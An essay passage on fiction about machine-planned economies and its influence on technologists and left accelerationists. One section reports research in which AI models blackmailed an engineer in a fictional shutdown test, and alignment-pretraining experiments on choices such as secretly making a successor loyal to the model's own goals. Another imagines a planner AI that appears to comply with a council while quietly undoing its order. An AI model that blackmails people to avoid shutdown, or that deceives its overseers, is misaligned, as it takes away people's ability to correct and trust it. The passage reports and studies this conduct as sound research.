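Matthew De Abaitua's *If Then* (2015) offers a different reply to Hayek, in which the planner collects the missing knowledge from people's bodies. After an economic collapse, a system called the Process governs the English town of Lewes. As Stainforth and Walton describe it, the townspeople wear implants that report their physical condition, and the Process makes and distributes what it calculates they need, with fairness as its overriding aim. A woman named Jane wears a dress with uncomfortable straps. Her irritation goes into the data without her having to complain, and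 the next batch of dresses will be different.

The implant would capture some of what Asimov's cotton buyers couldn't put into words, but it can only record that the straps chafe. It doesn't show whether Jane would put up with them for a prettier dress, which is the kind of thing a price would reveal. No one can see how the Process weighs one person against another, either. It evolved partly from old programs for finance, dating, market research and national security, so it may keep some habits of the former economy. It sets aside time for a street market that serves no economic purpose, because its measures of happiness suggest that people like haggling. It also decides that certain people must leave town, and a bailiff named James turns them out of their homes. The Process was meant to be fair, but those people can't appeal or find out what they did to deserve eviction.

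MacLeod has since imagined a friendlier version in *Beyond the Hallowed Sky* (2021), set around 2070. An artificial intelligence named Iskander anticipates the wishes of everyone in a European union where many people work in cooperatives. Redfern Jon Barrett, reviewing the novel in Strange Horizons, calls Iskander a prelude to a moneyless society and finds it equally witty and opaque. Only a floating city of 947 citizens in the atmosphere of Venus already does without money. MacLeod is wary of machines like Iskander. He told The Herald that an AI's motives would have to be either built in or self-generated, and that self-generated ones might have nothing to do with anything people find attractive.

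The Chilean writer Jorge Baradit based the planner in his novel *Synco* (2008) on Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government worked on between 1971 and 1973. The project was meant to help manage nationalised factories with one computer and a network of telex machines, but a military coup ended it. In the novel the coup fails, the network is completed, and it grows into an all-seeing tyrant. Stainforth and Walton object that Baradit treats this outcome as inevitable. Stafford Beer, the British adviser on the real project, had intended it to give workers more say and to fight bureaucracy. Baradit takes for granted that the planner would work, and Stainforth and Walton are right that he doesn't explain how it becomes a tyrant.

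Hao Jingfang, who has a doctorate in economics, contrasts two economies in *Vagabonds* (2016), which Ken Liu translated into English in 2020. Her heroine, Luoying, returns to Mars in 2201 after five years as a student on Earth, where everything, including ideas, is for sale. On Mars the state pays living allowances, everyone belongs to a workshop, and all scientific and artistic work goes into a shared database that anyone may use. Workshops compete for budgets instead of customers. Most Martians live in one city under glass, which makes their economy far easier to survey than the Soviet one. Hao shows it working reasonably well, and her doubts are about the people who run it rather than a sinister machine. A Martian can't easily leave a workshop, and Luoying discovers that the authorities had punished her parents for their dissent. Having lived in both systems, she can't settle comfortably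 in either. Her difficulty resembles that of Le Guin's Shevek, who travels in the other direction.

*Everything for Everyone* (2022), by the American sociologists M. E. O'Brien and Eman Abdelhadi, consists of invented interviews, dated around 2070, with people who lived through a revolution in New York. One of them, Miss Kelley, helped to seize the wholesale food market at Hunts Point in the Bronx and give the food to hungry neighbours. Afterwards, communes take over housing, cooking and childcare, and assemblies decide what to produce and who gets it, with almost no help from a machine planner.

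Members of an assembly know things about their own district that no ministry would, which partly answers Hayek's argument. Assemblies are poorly suited to answering Mises's, since no meeting could get through the millions of products on Nove's list. They would have to set priorities and leave the rest to someone else, or to a program, which would raise the usual questions about the weights again. O'Brien and Abdelhadi are more interested in how people recover from the violence of the old world and look after one another. Their planners stay good because they are also the people being planned for. This is convincing for a kitchen that feeds two hundred people, but less convincing for a continent's insulin supply.

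### Whether it works and whether it stays good

Most of these novelists show that they know the calculation argument. But when they ask whether a machine will keep serving people, they usually write about an artificial intelligence for which the economics are trivial, as with Prime Intellect, or about machines that don't do the planning, as in *The Cassini Division* and *2312*. *If Then* comes closest to examining both whether a machine can plan an economy and whether that same machine will keep serving people.

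The division may come from the debate itself. Economists had argued about feasibility for seventy years and had a large, failed example to discuss, but they had no machine planner whose motives anyone could examine. C4SS's *History of an Idea*, an essay from a free-market anarchist site, points out that even on feasibility, many writers focused on the easier target of computing speed. Econlib's *socialist fantasies* suggests that the debate should move on from feasibility, because if a computer could one day run an economy, the more important question would be whether using it that way would liberate or enslave people.

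Two novels of 2025 go further in that direction. In Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried*, the countries of western Europe have handed government to AI prime ministers, which people accepted because they seemed more efficient and impartial than politicians. Money and markets remain, so the machines steer the economy without replacing its prices. Then one of them starts to malfunction, and citizens find they have forgotten how to govern without it. The novel also depicts a dictatorship whose president stays in office by moving his mind into new bodies, so it doesn't present rule by one man as a safe alternative to rule by machines.

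*Red Heart*, by the AI researcher Max Harms, is set in a secret Chinese project to build an AI that wants above all to let people correct it. The economy hardly figures in the novel, which is about what happens if this approach succeeds. Harms has argued for the approach in his research. An AI that accepts every correction would pass the test that Asimov's Machines failed, but it would behave as well or as badly as the people entitled to correct it.

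## What technologists took from these books

Max Harms based a novel on his AI research, and critics and journalists often say that novels about planning machines have also influenced the people who build AI. Several heads of AI companies praise Banks in public, which gives the claim some support. But naming a ship after one of Banks's shows only that a founder likes the name, and a founder who praises a novel may have agreed with it before reading it. Better evidence would connect a particular belief or decision to a particular book, ideally in a letter or note from the time.

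### Musk and the Culture

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has been citing Banks for more than a decade. In January 2015 he named one of SpaceX's floating landing platforms *Just Read the Instructions* and announced that the next would be *Of Course I Still Love You*. Both are names of conscious starships in *The Player of Games*. At this point Musk had borrowed Banks's humorous ship names but not his ideas about government.

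In June 2018, Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" on Twitter. Carroll recalls in *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* that a Guardian writer wondered whether Musk had read any of the books. Gillis (2018) points out in *Is Elon Musk an Anarchist?* that Musk was in a labour dispute at the time. Musk also wrote that socialism versus capitalism "is not even the right question" and that avoiding monopolies is what matters. This fits Banks's fiction badly, since a Hub that runs an Orbital's factories and transport is nearly a complete monopoly, although it charges nothing.

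When Time magazine made him Person of the Year in 2021, Musk said that by anarchism he meant "that you're not under anyone's thumb", not chaos. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Politically, He's a "Utopian Anarchist"*, also quotes him on a utopia with plenty for everyone. At an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, he said that money would eventually stop being relevant if AI and robotics kept improving, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'* (2025). Gulf News' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional,' money 'irrelevant' due to AI* reports that he compared future work to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people do for pleasure although shops sell them. He then said that the Culture novels give a sense of "a probable positive AI future", as quoted in Business Today's *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and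 cash* (2025).

Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk, Richest Person in the World, Claims Technology Will Make Money 'Irrelevant'* notes that he didn't elaborate on his reasons for thinking work will be optional. His forecast about money also has a gap in it. Musk said that electricity and mass would still be constraints, and anything scarce has a shadow price above zero. Suppose ten billion people each want robots and computers that draw 10 kilowatts. Together they need

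10 billion × 10 kilowatts = 100 terawatts,

which is about five times the rate at which humanity now uses energy in all its forms. Until the supply catches up, somebody has to decide who gets the power, whether by price, ration, vote or machine planner. Banks avoided the problem with the Energy Grid, which he admitted he couldn't explain. He also did away with private property, and abundance alone doesn't settle who owns the robots.

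The strongest case that Banks influenced a technologist's decision involves brain implants rather than money. In his novels, a *neural lace* is a mesh that grows through a person's brain and connects it to machines. Musk used the term at a technology conference in June 2016, the year he co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink. He said that people without such a link might end up as house cats beside a superintelligent AI. Banks had described the humans on a starship as somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites, and thought they could be very happy there. If Banks influenced him here, Musk adopted the idea of the device but rejected that way of life.

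Several critics think Musk has misread Banks's books. *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don't Understand Him* (Lawyers, Guns and Money, 2025) is by someone who has led at least ten discussions of *The Player of Games* in a course on science fiction and politics, and who was once fairly forgiving of such misreadings because plenty of readers miss a novel's politics. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, mentions the standing joke that tech billionaires use warnings as handbooks. He finds Musk's case more complicated because the Culture really is a utopia, and he blames Musk's class as well as his money for what Musk fails to see in it. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends Musk and Jeff Bezos against a Guardian critic, even though it quotes Banks saying that he pretty much despised American libertarianism.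 This disagreement doesn't settle whether Banks influenced Musk, because people can also act on a misreading.

### A book club, a podcast and an essay

Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's connection with Banks is much slighter. In the summer of 2015 he chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading group. EarlyWord's *Zuckerberg Picks SF Classic* (2015) reports that it was his first fiction pick. In a post quoted by Adweek, he called it a change of pace from recent social science books and described "an advanced civilization with AI and a vibrant culture". This is faint praise, and it doesn't mention planning. In a question session reported in Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Read Iain M. Banks' Player Of Games*, he brought up a possible mathematical law of human social relationships. Such a law would be very useful to a planner, but he didn't connect it with the novel.

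Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to read this sci-fi novel* said the book is about technology that gives more power to the people who control it. This is nearly backwards, since the Minds control almost everything in the Culture and leave very little to the people.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called Banks's *Consider Phlebas* formative on the company's podcast in August 2024. He said he had read it while working on the computer game *Theme Park* in the early 1990s, and that he still considered the Culture the best picture of a good future after human-level AI. He read the book before co-founding DeepMind in 2010, so it could have influenced his work there. But he was recalling his teens some thirty years later, and he didn't trace any particular decision to the book, whose hero fights against the Culture.

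Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites *The Player of Games* in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He uses Gurgeh's victory over an emperor, at a game designed by a ruthless society, to illustrate his hope that values such as fairness and cooperation tend to win even under rules that favour ruthlessness. The story isn't evidence for that hope, because Banks decided who would win, and because the Minds had blackmailed Gurgeh into playing.

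Amodei's remarks on the economy come closer to machine planning. He expects people to keep useful work for some time, but thinks AI may eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic arrangement no longer makes sense. One possibility he raises is an economy in which AI systems give resources to people according to what the AIs think is worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. These AIs would be machine planners, at least of how resources are distributed. If they scored raising a child at 3 and painting a picture at 1, painters would want to know the reason for their score and how to appeal against it. Amodei doesn't work out these details, and he says that every such proposal has many possible problems and would need a lot of experiment.

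Amodei doesn't credit this idea to Banks. He instead mentions Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), where people spend "Whuffie", a running score of what others think of them. Whuffie resembles the neighbours' opinion on Le Guin's Anarres, but it is used as a currency. Earlier in the essay, Amodei warns that a science-fiction tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously, so he had a reason to leave Banks out. His decision to include Banks anyway suggests that the book matters to him, but it doesn't show that he would think differently if he had never read it.

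### Would they have thought so anyway?

People tend to cite books that agree with them, so praise is poor evidence of influence. Suppose that nine in ten founders whose minds Banks had changed would praise him, and so would eight in ten who already held such views and merely enjoyed the novels. Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and then hears a founder praise Banks, should raise the probability of influence to

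0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53,

which is hardly higher than before. A detail that could only have come from the novels would count for more, as "neural lace" does for Musk. So would a belief that is inconvenient for the person who holds it. Musk's forecast about money is convenient for him, since Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanlike robot that he promotes as a solution to poverty.

For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They concluded that literature plays a role in what researchers work on, why they chose the career, how they form communities, how they explain their science, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine technology and society developing together. They offer these six areas as the basis for a systematic classification.

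Twenty interviews can show that fiction plays a role for some researchers, but not how common that is. If one researcher in ten had chosen a topic because of a novel, even a random sample of twenty would include none of them about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). People may also remember a favourite book as more decisive than it was. The study has no comparison group of people who loved the same novels but went into other fields, and it covers reading in general, not novels about planned economies. Still, its results make it harder to dismiss fiction as unimportant to the field.

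Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, assembled an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon (1916–2001), a founder of AI, to trace how literature influenced his life and work. A historian who wanted to do the same for Musk or Hassabis would need their notes and letters from before they were asked about Banks on stage, because papers from the time are less open to flattering hindsight than later recollections.

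### Red Plenty as a case study

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, recorded a change of mind soon after finishing *Red Plenty*, in a 2014 review on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which was popular among people who worry about AI. He had always thought it a poor insult to say that clever, technical people are drawn to communism, because the ones he knew were mostly libertarians. The book made him realise that he was "super attracted to Communism" himself. He saw people who understood the waste around them, had a whole state behind them, and only needed to solve the equations. This is better evidence of influence than anything the founders have said, because the book led him away from his earlier view.

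The attraction led him to wonder whether Glushkov had merely been early. He took the novel's figure of a hundred million years for Glushkov's program and assumed that computers had doubled in power about 25 times since 1960:

100,000,000 ÷ 2²⁵ ≈ 3 years,

or three days on 365 machines. He offered this as a might-have-been, and his commenters quickly found what it leaves out. One of them, memeticengineer, went back to a story in the review about a Siberian pig farmer who needs wood for sties so that his animals won't freeze. The planners mostly deal with warmer regions and have allocated him none, so he buys some illegally from a factory that was about to burn it, and gets years of hard labour. A faster computer wouldn't have known that the pigs were cold. Another commenter, Glen Raphael, added that even if the farmer could report his need, he would have a reason to ask for enough wood to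 enlarge his house.

Alexander came to read the book as a warning about goals. He uses the name Moloch for the process in which people each respond sensibly to their situation but together produce a result none of them wants. The Soviets set out to make the economy serve people, but ended up with factories that spoiled good materials to meet targets for things nobody needed. Moloch, he wrote, had "ended up stronger than ever". When a commenter joked that by this account communism had never really been tried, Alexander replied that part of what makes a plan optimal is that it can be carried out.

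Some readers of Shalizi's essay on planning extended its argument to AI. Shalizi had warned that if planning is no real alternative to capitalism, those at the top of the market will be tempted to keep more and more of what it produces. One reader asked whether an AI that took their place and collected the same profits would count as friendly. Another answered that it would depend on whether the AI moved money from things people wouldn't want on reflection to things they would, and doubted that a very powerful AI would bother with the financial system at all. Reading about Soviet planning had led these readers to consider machines that can run an economy but might not mean well, a combination that few of the novelists had examined.

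In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the opposite assumption, that the machines are safe and the economic problem is solved, and asks what would be left for people to do. Paid jobs would go first, but shopping, exercise, study and much of bringing up children would also lose their practical point if a machine or a drug could get the same result with less trouble. Banks's volunteer at a shipyard that needs no workers faces a mild form of this problem. Yudkowsky had objected that the Minds take the important decisions away from people. Bostrom's problem would remain even if people made every decision themselves, because they could still get whatever they chose so easily.

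### Stories in the training text

Fiction could also affect AI without persuading any founders, because developers train language models on text that includes science fiction and discussions of it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which an engineer was about to shut them down. A year later the company said the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

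*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In a test where it could act by itself, the model apparently treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It did worse when the AI in the test was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

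They then tried better stories, using a model to write fiction in which an AI follows Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one). Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator explained what the character was thinking.

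Chats in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma needed less training data than fiction. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice on close copies of the tests. The success of stories about good AIs also doesn't prove that stories about bad ones caused the blackmail, since extra training on kind behaviour might help whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about a kind, ethical AI might work.

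*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of bad examples more directly, by removing them. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. Some models got ordinary web text. Others had most discussion of AI filtered out, or got extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly or well. The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The questions were based on articles and textbooks about AI safety, but the extra documents covered only situations from the articles. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before the models had any training as assistants.

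| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74 | 68 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 |

What models read about AI clearly affected their choices, but the filter removed news and research as well as villains such as HAL 9000, so the improvement in the second row can't be attributed to the loss of fiction. Oddly, once trained as an assistant and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen extra bad examples throughout chose badly less often than the ordinary model, 21 percent of the time against 34 percent. The model with good examples did so 9 percent of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has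 seen it early. If so, removing every sinister computer from the training text could backfire.

Tice and colleagues also tried stories, which did much worse than the plain documents. One set was out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal artificial companion. Another had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. Much of the text in fiction is scenery and plot, and the plain documents were much closer to the test questions, so either could explain the gap. Anthropic got more encouraging results with larger models and stories that explained the character's reasons. The two teams also used different tests, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once.

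Neither experiment isolates the effect of fiction about planned economies. The ten Culture books contain perhaps 2 million tokens, so even if a 500-billion-token collection included every page, they would make up 0.0004 percent of it. Reviews and arguments about Banks would increase his share somewhat, but Tice and colleagues added 2,500 times as much text as the books contain to get their effects.

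Anyone who ran the experiment with planner fiction would also have to decide which stories show an AI behaving well. Asimov's Machines prevent war and hunger, but they also ruin their critics and hide what they are doing. A researcher could train one model on stories like Asimov's and an otherwise identical model on stories in which the planner publishes its figures and obeys votes. Each model would then manage a simulated city's food supply, and partway through, the city council would order more bread and less meat. The researcher would need to check the deliveries as well as the model's reply, since a model that behaved like Asimov's Machines might agree and then adjust its supply orders to cancel out the council's decision.

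## What the left accelerationists took from these books

Musk expects money to disappear through the success of companies like his own. A group of left-wing writers hoped for a similar abundance but thought such companies stood in its way. *Left accelerationism* is the view, set out in the 2010s, that the left should push automation and planning technology forward to get beyond capitalism. The word has a precedent in Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), in which "Accelerationists" want to give ordinary people the technology their rulers keep for themselves.

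### A manifesto that names no novel

The movement's founding text is the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), which Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They argue that the left should use capitalism's existing infrastructure as a "springboard" instead of smashing it, and that any economy after capitalism will need planning. They cite real precedents, namely Chile's Project Cybersyn and the Soviet experiments with linear programming. Spufford had told the Soviet story in *Red Plenty* three years earlier, so they may have got it from him, but they could also have read the historians. When an interviewer asked about planning, they said that they had found the theory of market socialism inadequate and thought a plan could distribute goods more rationally, so the link to the novels is only a resemblance.

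Williams and Srnicek want to combine the command of "The Plan" with the improvised order of "The Network", under an authority that people control collectively. They don't describe how anyone in the Network could overrule the Plan. They write that real democracy "must be defined by its goal", collective self-mastery, and not simply by voting or assemblies. This makes it hard to tell whether a plan is democratic, since the goal doesn't provide the check that an election does when it produces a result the rulers didn't want. Calvin, for example, could say that Asimov's Machines met this definition because they were helping humanity to master its fate.

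In their later book, *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) draw motivation from the left's lost visions of the future, which included worlds of leisure and "Soviet-era cosmic communism". They complain that the left now dreams of much less although it has far better machines, and suggest that computer simulation could revive economic planning. The Quietus' *Real And Unconstrained Utopias* describes the book as an attempt at a left-wing "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real. Khrushchev's promise of communism by 1980 was a similar fiction, and *Red Plenty* is about people who tried to make it real and failed.

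According to Architexturez, *Inventing the Future* calls for production and distribution to be "democratically delegated to a largely automated infrastructure". But people can delegate a job democratically and then be unable to take it back, as happened to the voters in Asimov's "Franchise".

### Dyer-Witheford starts from Spufford

Nick Dyer-Witheford, a media scholar in Canada, says in *Red Plenty Platforms* (2013) that he takes Spufford's novel as his starting point. The novel appeared soon after the financial crash of 2008, and he thinks readers could take it either as a warning that there is no alternative to capitalism or as a reminder of unrealised possibilities. He pursues the second reading by asking what computers a "red plenty" would need today.

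He begins with speed. The historian Benjamin Peters had told him that the fastest computer of 2019 would be roughly 100 billion times as fast as the machines Soviet planners had in 1969. That doesn't answer Shalizi, whose estimate of a thousand years to compute one plan already assumed a desktop computer of 2012. Dyer-Witheford's better point is that planners would use a supercomputer. Titan, the record holder when he wrote, performed 17.6 quadrillion operations a second. If a desktop performs 100 billion, Titan is

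17.6 quadrillion ÷ 100 billion = 176,000

times as fast. The thousand years shrink to about two days, provided that Titan's processors can share the work perfectly, which Shalizi doubted.

Dyer-Witheford answers Hayek's objection, which was about data, with the example of Wal-Mart. By the mid-2000s the company was tracking over 680 million distinct products a week and 20 million customer transactions a day. He argues that with sensors and tags on everything, the calculation problem is disappearing. But a sensor at Spufford's viscose works would have shown that the machine was broken, not that the managers had broken it on purpose. Dyer-Witheford mentions that false reports played a major part in the Soviet collapse, but better sensors don't remove people's reasons for making them.

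He knows that so much data in one place will make readers fear an all-seeing state, so he looks for ways to keep planning democratic. One is the "plan factory", which the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis proposed in 1957:

1. A computer stores what each industry can produce and what inputs it needs.
2. The factory's staff use it to draw up several plans, which might differ in how much people consume now and how much they invest.
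3. They work out the consequences of each plan, and everyone votes.
4. Local workers' councils carry out the winning plan, and the factory revises it when necessary.

This is more specific than anything Banks wrote about how citizens might choose a plan's goals. However, the staff still choose which plans go on the ballot. If 1,000 plans are possible and they offer three, they have ruled out 997 before anyone votes. Bellamy's Bostonians could at least petition for goods the officials had not thought to offer.

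Participatory planning can also involve many meetings. Dyer-Witheford suggests that people could leave some of the bargaining to "communist software agents", programs that negotiate with one another at the speed of stock-trading algorithms, within limits people have set. He imagines an agent instructed to keep carbon dioxide below 300 parts per million, raise the incomes of the poorest fifth and not increase the labour needed for a cup of coffee. The air already contained nearly 400 parts per million in 2013, so no five-year plan could have met the first limit. The agent would have to report failure or choose how much extra carbon dioxide to accept in return for higher incomes. If it made that choice, it would be writing part of the objective function, possibly without its user ever finding out.

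He also wants streams of data to update the chosen plan constantly, which would help when a bridge collapses or a harvest fails. But the plan people voted for in January could look quite different by June, and he doesn't say how large a change would require a new vote.

Dyer-Witheford ends by naming Banks, MacLeod and the American novelist Chris Moriarty among the influences on his communism. He also lists tektology, the theory of organisation that Bogdanov developed after *Red Star*. He treats the novels as inspiration and doesn't discuss their warnings. He expects AI to become an ally of human emancipation. He tells those who fear it that these machines would start out programmed for human welfare and ecological protection instead of profit and war, but Williamson's humanoids also started out with a benevolent goal.

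*How Sci-Fi Shaped Socialism* (2020), from the socialist magazine *Tribune*, comes closer to Banks's own doubts. It reads the Culture series as a long study of the ethics of intervention, in which socialist forces manoeuvre hierarchical states into freeing their people. It also calls the story of the Soviet failure more instructive than opponents of the Soviet Union have admitted.

### Replicators, parking meters and solar panels

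Peter Frase makes the most systematic use of fiction. In *Four Futures* (2016), he assumes that machines can do most human work and asks whether there will be enough resources for everyone, and whether people will be equal. The answers give him four possible societies:

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism | Rentism |
| Scarcity | Socialism | Exterminism |

Each chapter of Peter Frase's *Four Futures* begins with a work of science fiction, according to a review in boundary 2. The chapter on communism begins with *Star Trek*, where people ask a device called a replicator for whatever they need, as Frase explains in Truthout's *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*. The replicator only illustrates abundance, since nobody knows how to build one.

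The warnings Frase takes seriously are mostly about who owns the machine. P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day* traces rentism to his 2010 blog post "Anti-Star Trek", in which replicators exist but property rights keep goods scarce. If a replicator can make a cup of tea for one cent and the recipe's owner charges a dollar, the other 99 cents come from the law rather than from a shortage of tea. A planner could abolish the charge without using more resources, but the owner would fight to keep it.

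Frase also discusses Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, whose workers are miserable without jobs. In response, he cites German research that found long-term unemployed people became happier when they reached retirement age, although little else in their lives had changed. This suggests that much of their misery came from the stigma of unemployment. This is a fair reply to Vonnegut, but it ignores EPICAC, the computer that plans the novel's economy, which voters can't correct.

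Frase's socialist future still has scarcity, and he is willing to let its planners use prices. His example is Los Angeles, which varies its parking charges to keep a few spaces free on each block. The city sets the target and lets meter prices adjust to meet it, much as Emil wanted to do with factories in *Red Plenty*. Drivers who dislike the target can complain to the council or vote it out. The PopMatters review of *Four Futures* calls for more from the novels themselves and describes Frase's mentions of Robinson, MacLeod and Stross as "vague name-dropping".

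Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) has a title that sounds like a description of the Culture, and fans have stretched the slogan into "fully automated luxury gay space communism". But Bastani relies on falling costs instead of novels to show that abundance is possible. Solar panels, one of his main examples, have become about a fifth cheaper each time the world's total capacity has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel would cost

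0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of its original price. That is a huge saving, but it isn't free, and ten doublings mean building about a thousand times as many panels as there were at the start. Materials and land would still need allocating. Bastani leaves much of this to elected governments, which would provide services such as housing, transport and healthcare free to everyone. Voters could therefore remove his planners, which Banks's citizens can't do with a Hub. The resemblance to Banks is in the luxury, not in who governs.

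### Walmart in place of a novel

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski base *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) on an existing company. The critic Fredric Jameson had earlier called Wal-Mart "the shape of a Utopian future looming through the mist", a remark that Dyer-Witheford quotes. In *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued* (2019), Phillips and Rozworski say they quite like "the logistical marvel that is Walmart" but deny celebrating the company. Srnicek and Williams thank Rozworski in their acknowledgements. These connections are better evidence that the writers influenced one another than that a novel influenced them all.

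Inside Walmart, managers move goods between warehouses and shops by instruction, without selling them to one another. Ebb Magazine's *People's Republic of Walmart* compares the company's revenue with the output of the Soviet Union in 1970. That makes Walmart look bigger than it is, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers. If it buys a coat for $75 and sells it for $100, its revenue is $100, but it has added only $25 to national output. Walmart also buys the coats at market prices and doesn't plan how its suppliers make them.

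The book also discusses Sears, whose chief executive broke the company into units that competed with one another. The Baffler notes that Sears is now absent from the list of the world's biggest economies. The case shows that an internal market can damage a firm. But Sears was also losing customers to rivals that planned better, and without competitors nobody would have known which way of organising a shop was worse.

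Readers have used *Red Plenty* both for and against this argument. *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026), a blog post that recommends both books, calls such companies command-and-control systems and says they tend to treat workers no better than a Soviet factory manager did. The critic in P2P Foundation's *People's Republic of Walmart* reads the novel as a warning that faster computers and more data don't settle the matter, and adds that the "all kinds of data" a planner might collect could include scores for citizens' behaviour. Phillips and Rozworski agree that the real question is whether planning can be democratic. But Walmart isn't evidence that it can be, because executives set its goals and the staff can't vote them out.

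### What the critics would change

Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), doubts that robots are bringing abundance at all. He starts from a simple relation:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker.

If output grows by 6 percent a year and output per worker by 5 percent, jobs grow by about 1 percent. If output growth falls to 1 percent and growth in output per worker to 2 percent, jobs shrink by about 1 percent, even though machines are replacing labour more slowly than before. Benanav thinks this is roughly what has happened, and blames slow growth for the shortage of good jobs. He would share out the necessary work instead of waiting for machines to do it. Srnicek and Williams can reply that they present full automation as a political demand, not a forecast. That protects their programme from the objection, but then they can't use present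 trends as proof that plenty is near.

Benanav's other objection is about the plan's goal. In "How to Make a Pencil" (2020), which Agora's *The People's Republic of Walmart* quotes, he describes Phillips and Rozworski as arguing that corporate planning tools "now need only be adapted for socialist use". He answers that an algorithm can optimise only after people have reduced everything they care about to one score. Suppose one plan yields 100 trams and ten workplace injuries, and another yields 90 trams and two injuries. The first is better only if avoiding an injury is worth less than 1.25 trams. In two 2025 New Left Review essays on a "multi-criterial economy", Benanav argues that people should weigh such goals together in public when they decide on investment, instead of trusting one measure. His proposal resembles Castoriadis's vote between plans, so Benanav and Dyer-Witheford disagree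 less than their attitudes to technology suggest. It also resembles Le Guin's PDC meetings, and would need protection against people like Sabul who know how to dominate a committee.

In an essay on logistics in the journal Endnotes (2013), Jasper Bernes argues that companies built the global supply network to find cheap labour and get round strikes, so workers who seized it might have little use for much of it. In "Planning and Anarchy" (2020), he is also sceptical about the revival of computer planning. Williams and Srnicek, by contrast, insist that people "can and will" reprogramme these systems. Both sides are probably right about different parts. A port can deliver insulin as easily as cheap shirts, but software designed to time a warehouse worker's every movement would be harder to repurpose. Le Guin's settlers took a similar risk when they used computers in Abbenay to coordinate work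 and distribute goods.

Evgeny Morozov wants the left to look beyond the choice between prices and a central plan. In "Digital Socialism?" (2019), he argues that digital feedback could help people find and solve problems together in many different ways if private companies didn't own the systems that collect it. Public ownership would let people inspect those systems, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone listened to a complaint, as Tirin found when Divlab's computers repeated his posting. In *Techno-Utopianism, Counterfeit and Real* (2016), Carson argues from an anarchist position that supporters of top-down organisation dismiss open-source, networked production too quickly. That criticism doesn't apply to Dyer-Witheford, because free software and peer production are a large part of his scheme.

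The accelerationists' best general reply is in the manifesto, where Williams and Srnicek write that the 2008 crash revealed the danger of trusting mathematical models on faith, but that this is a problem of "illegitimate authority not of mathematics itself". *Red Plenty* partly supports them, since Kantorovich's method works and the rulers won't use his prices. But if they are right, the planners' authority matters more than their algorithms, and Williams and Srnicek also reserve a place in politics for "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion". A movement may need secrecy to survive its enemies, as MacLeod's rebels did with the Black Plan. If it stayed secretive after winning, citizens would be unable to correct its plan, just as Byerley was unable to correct the Machines.
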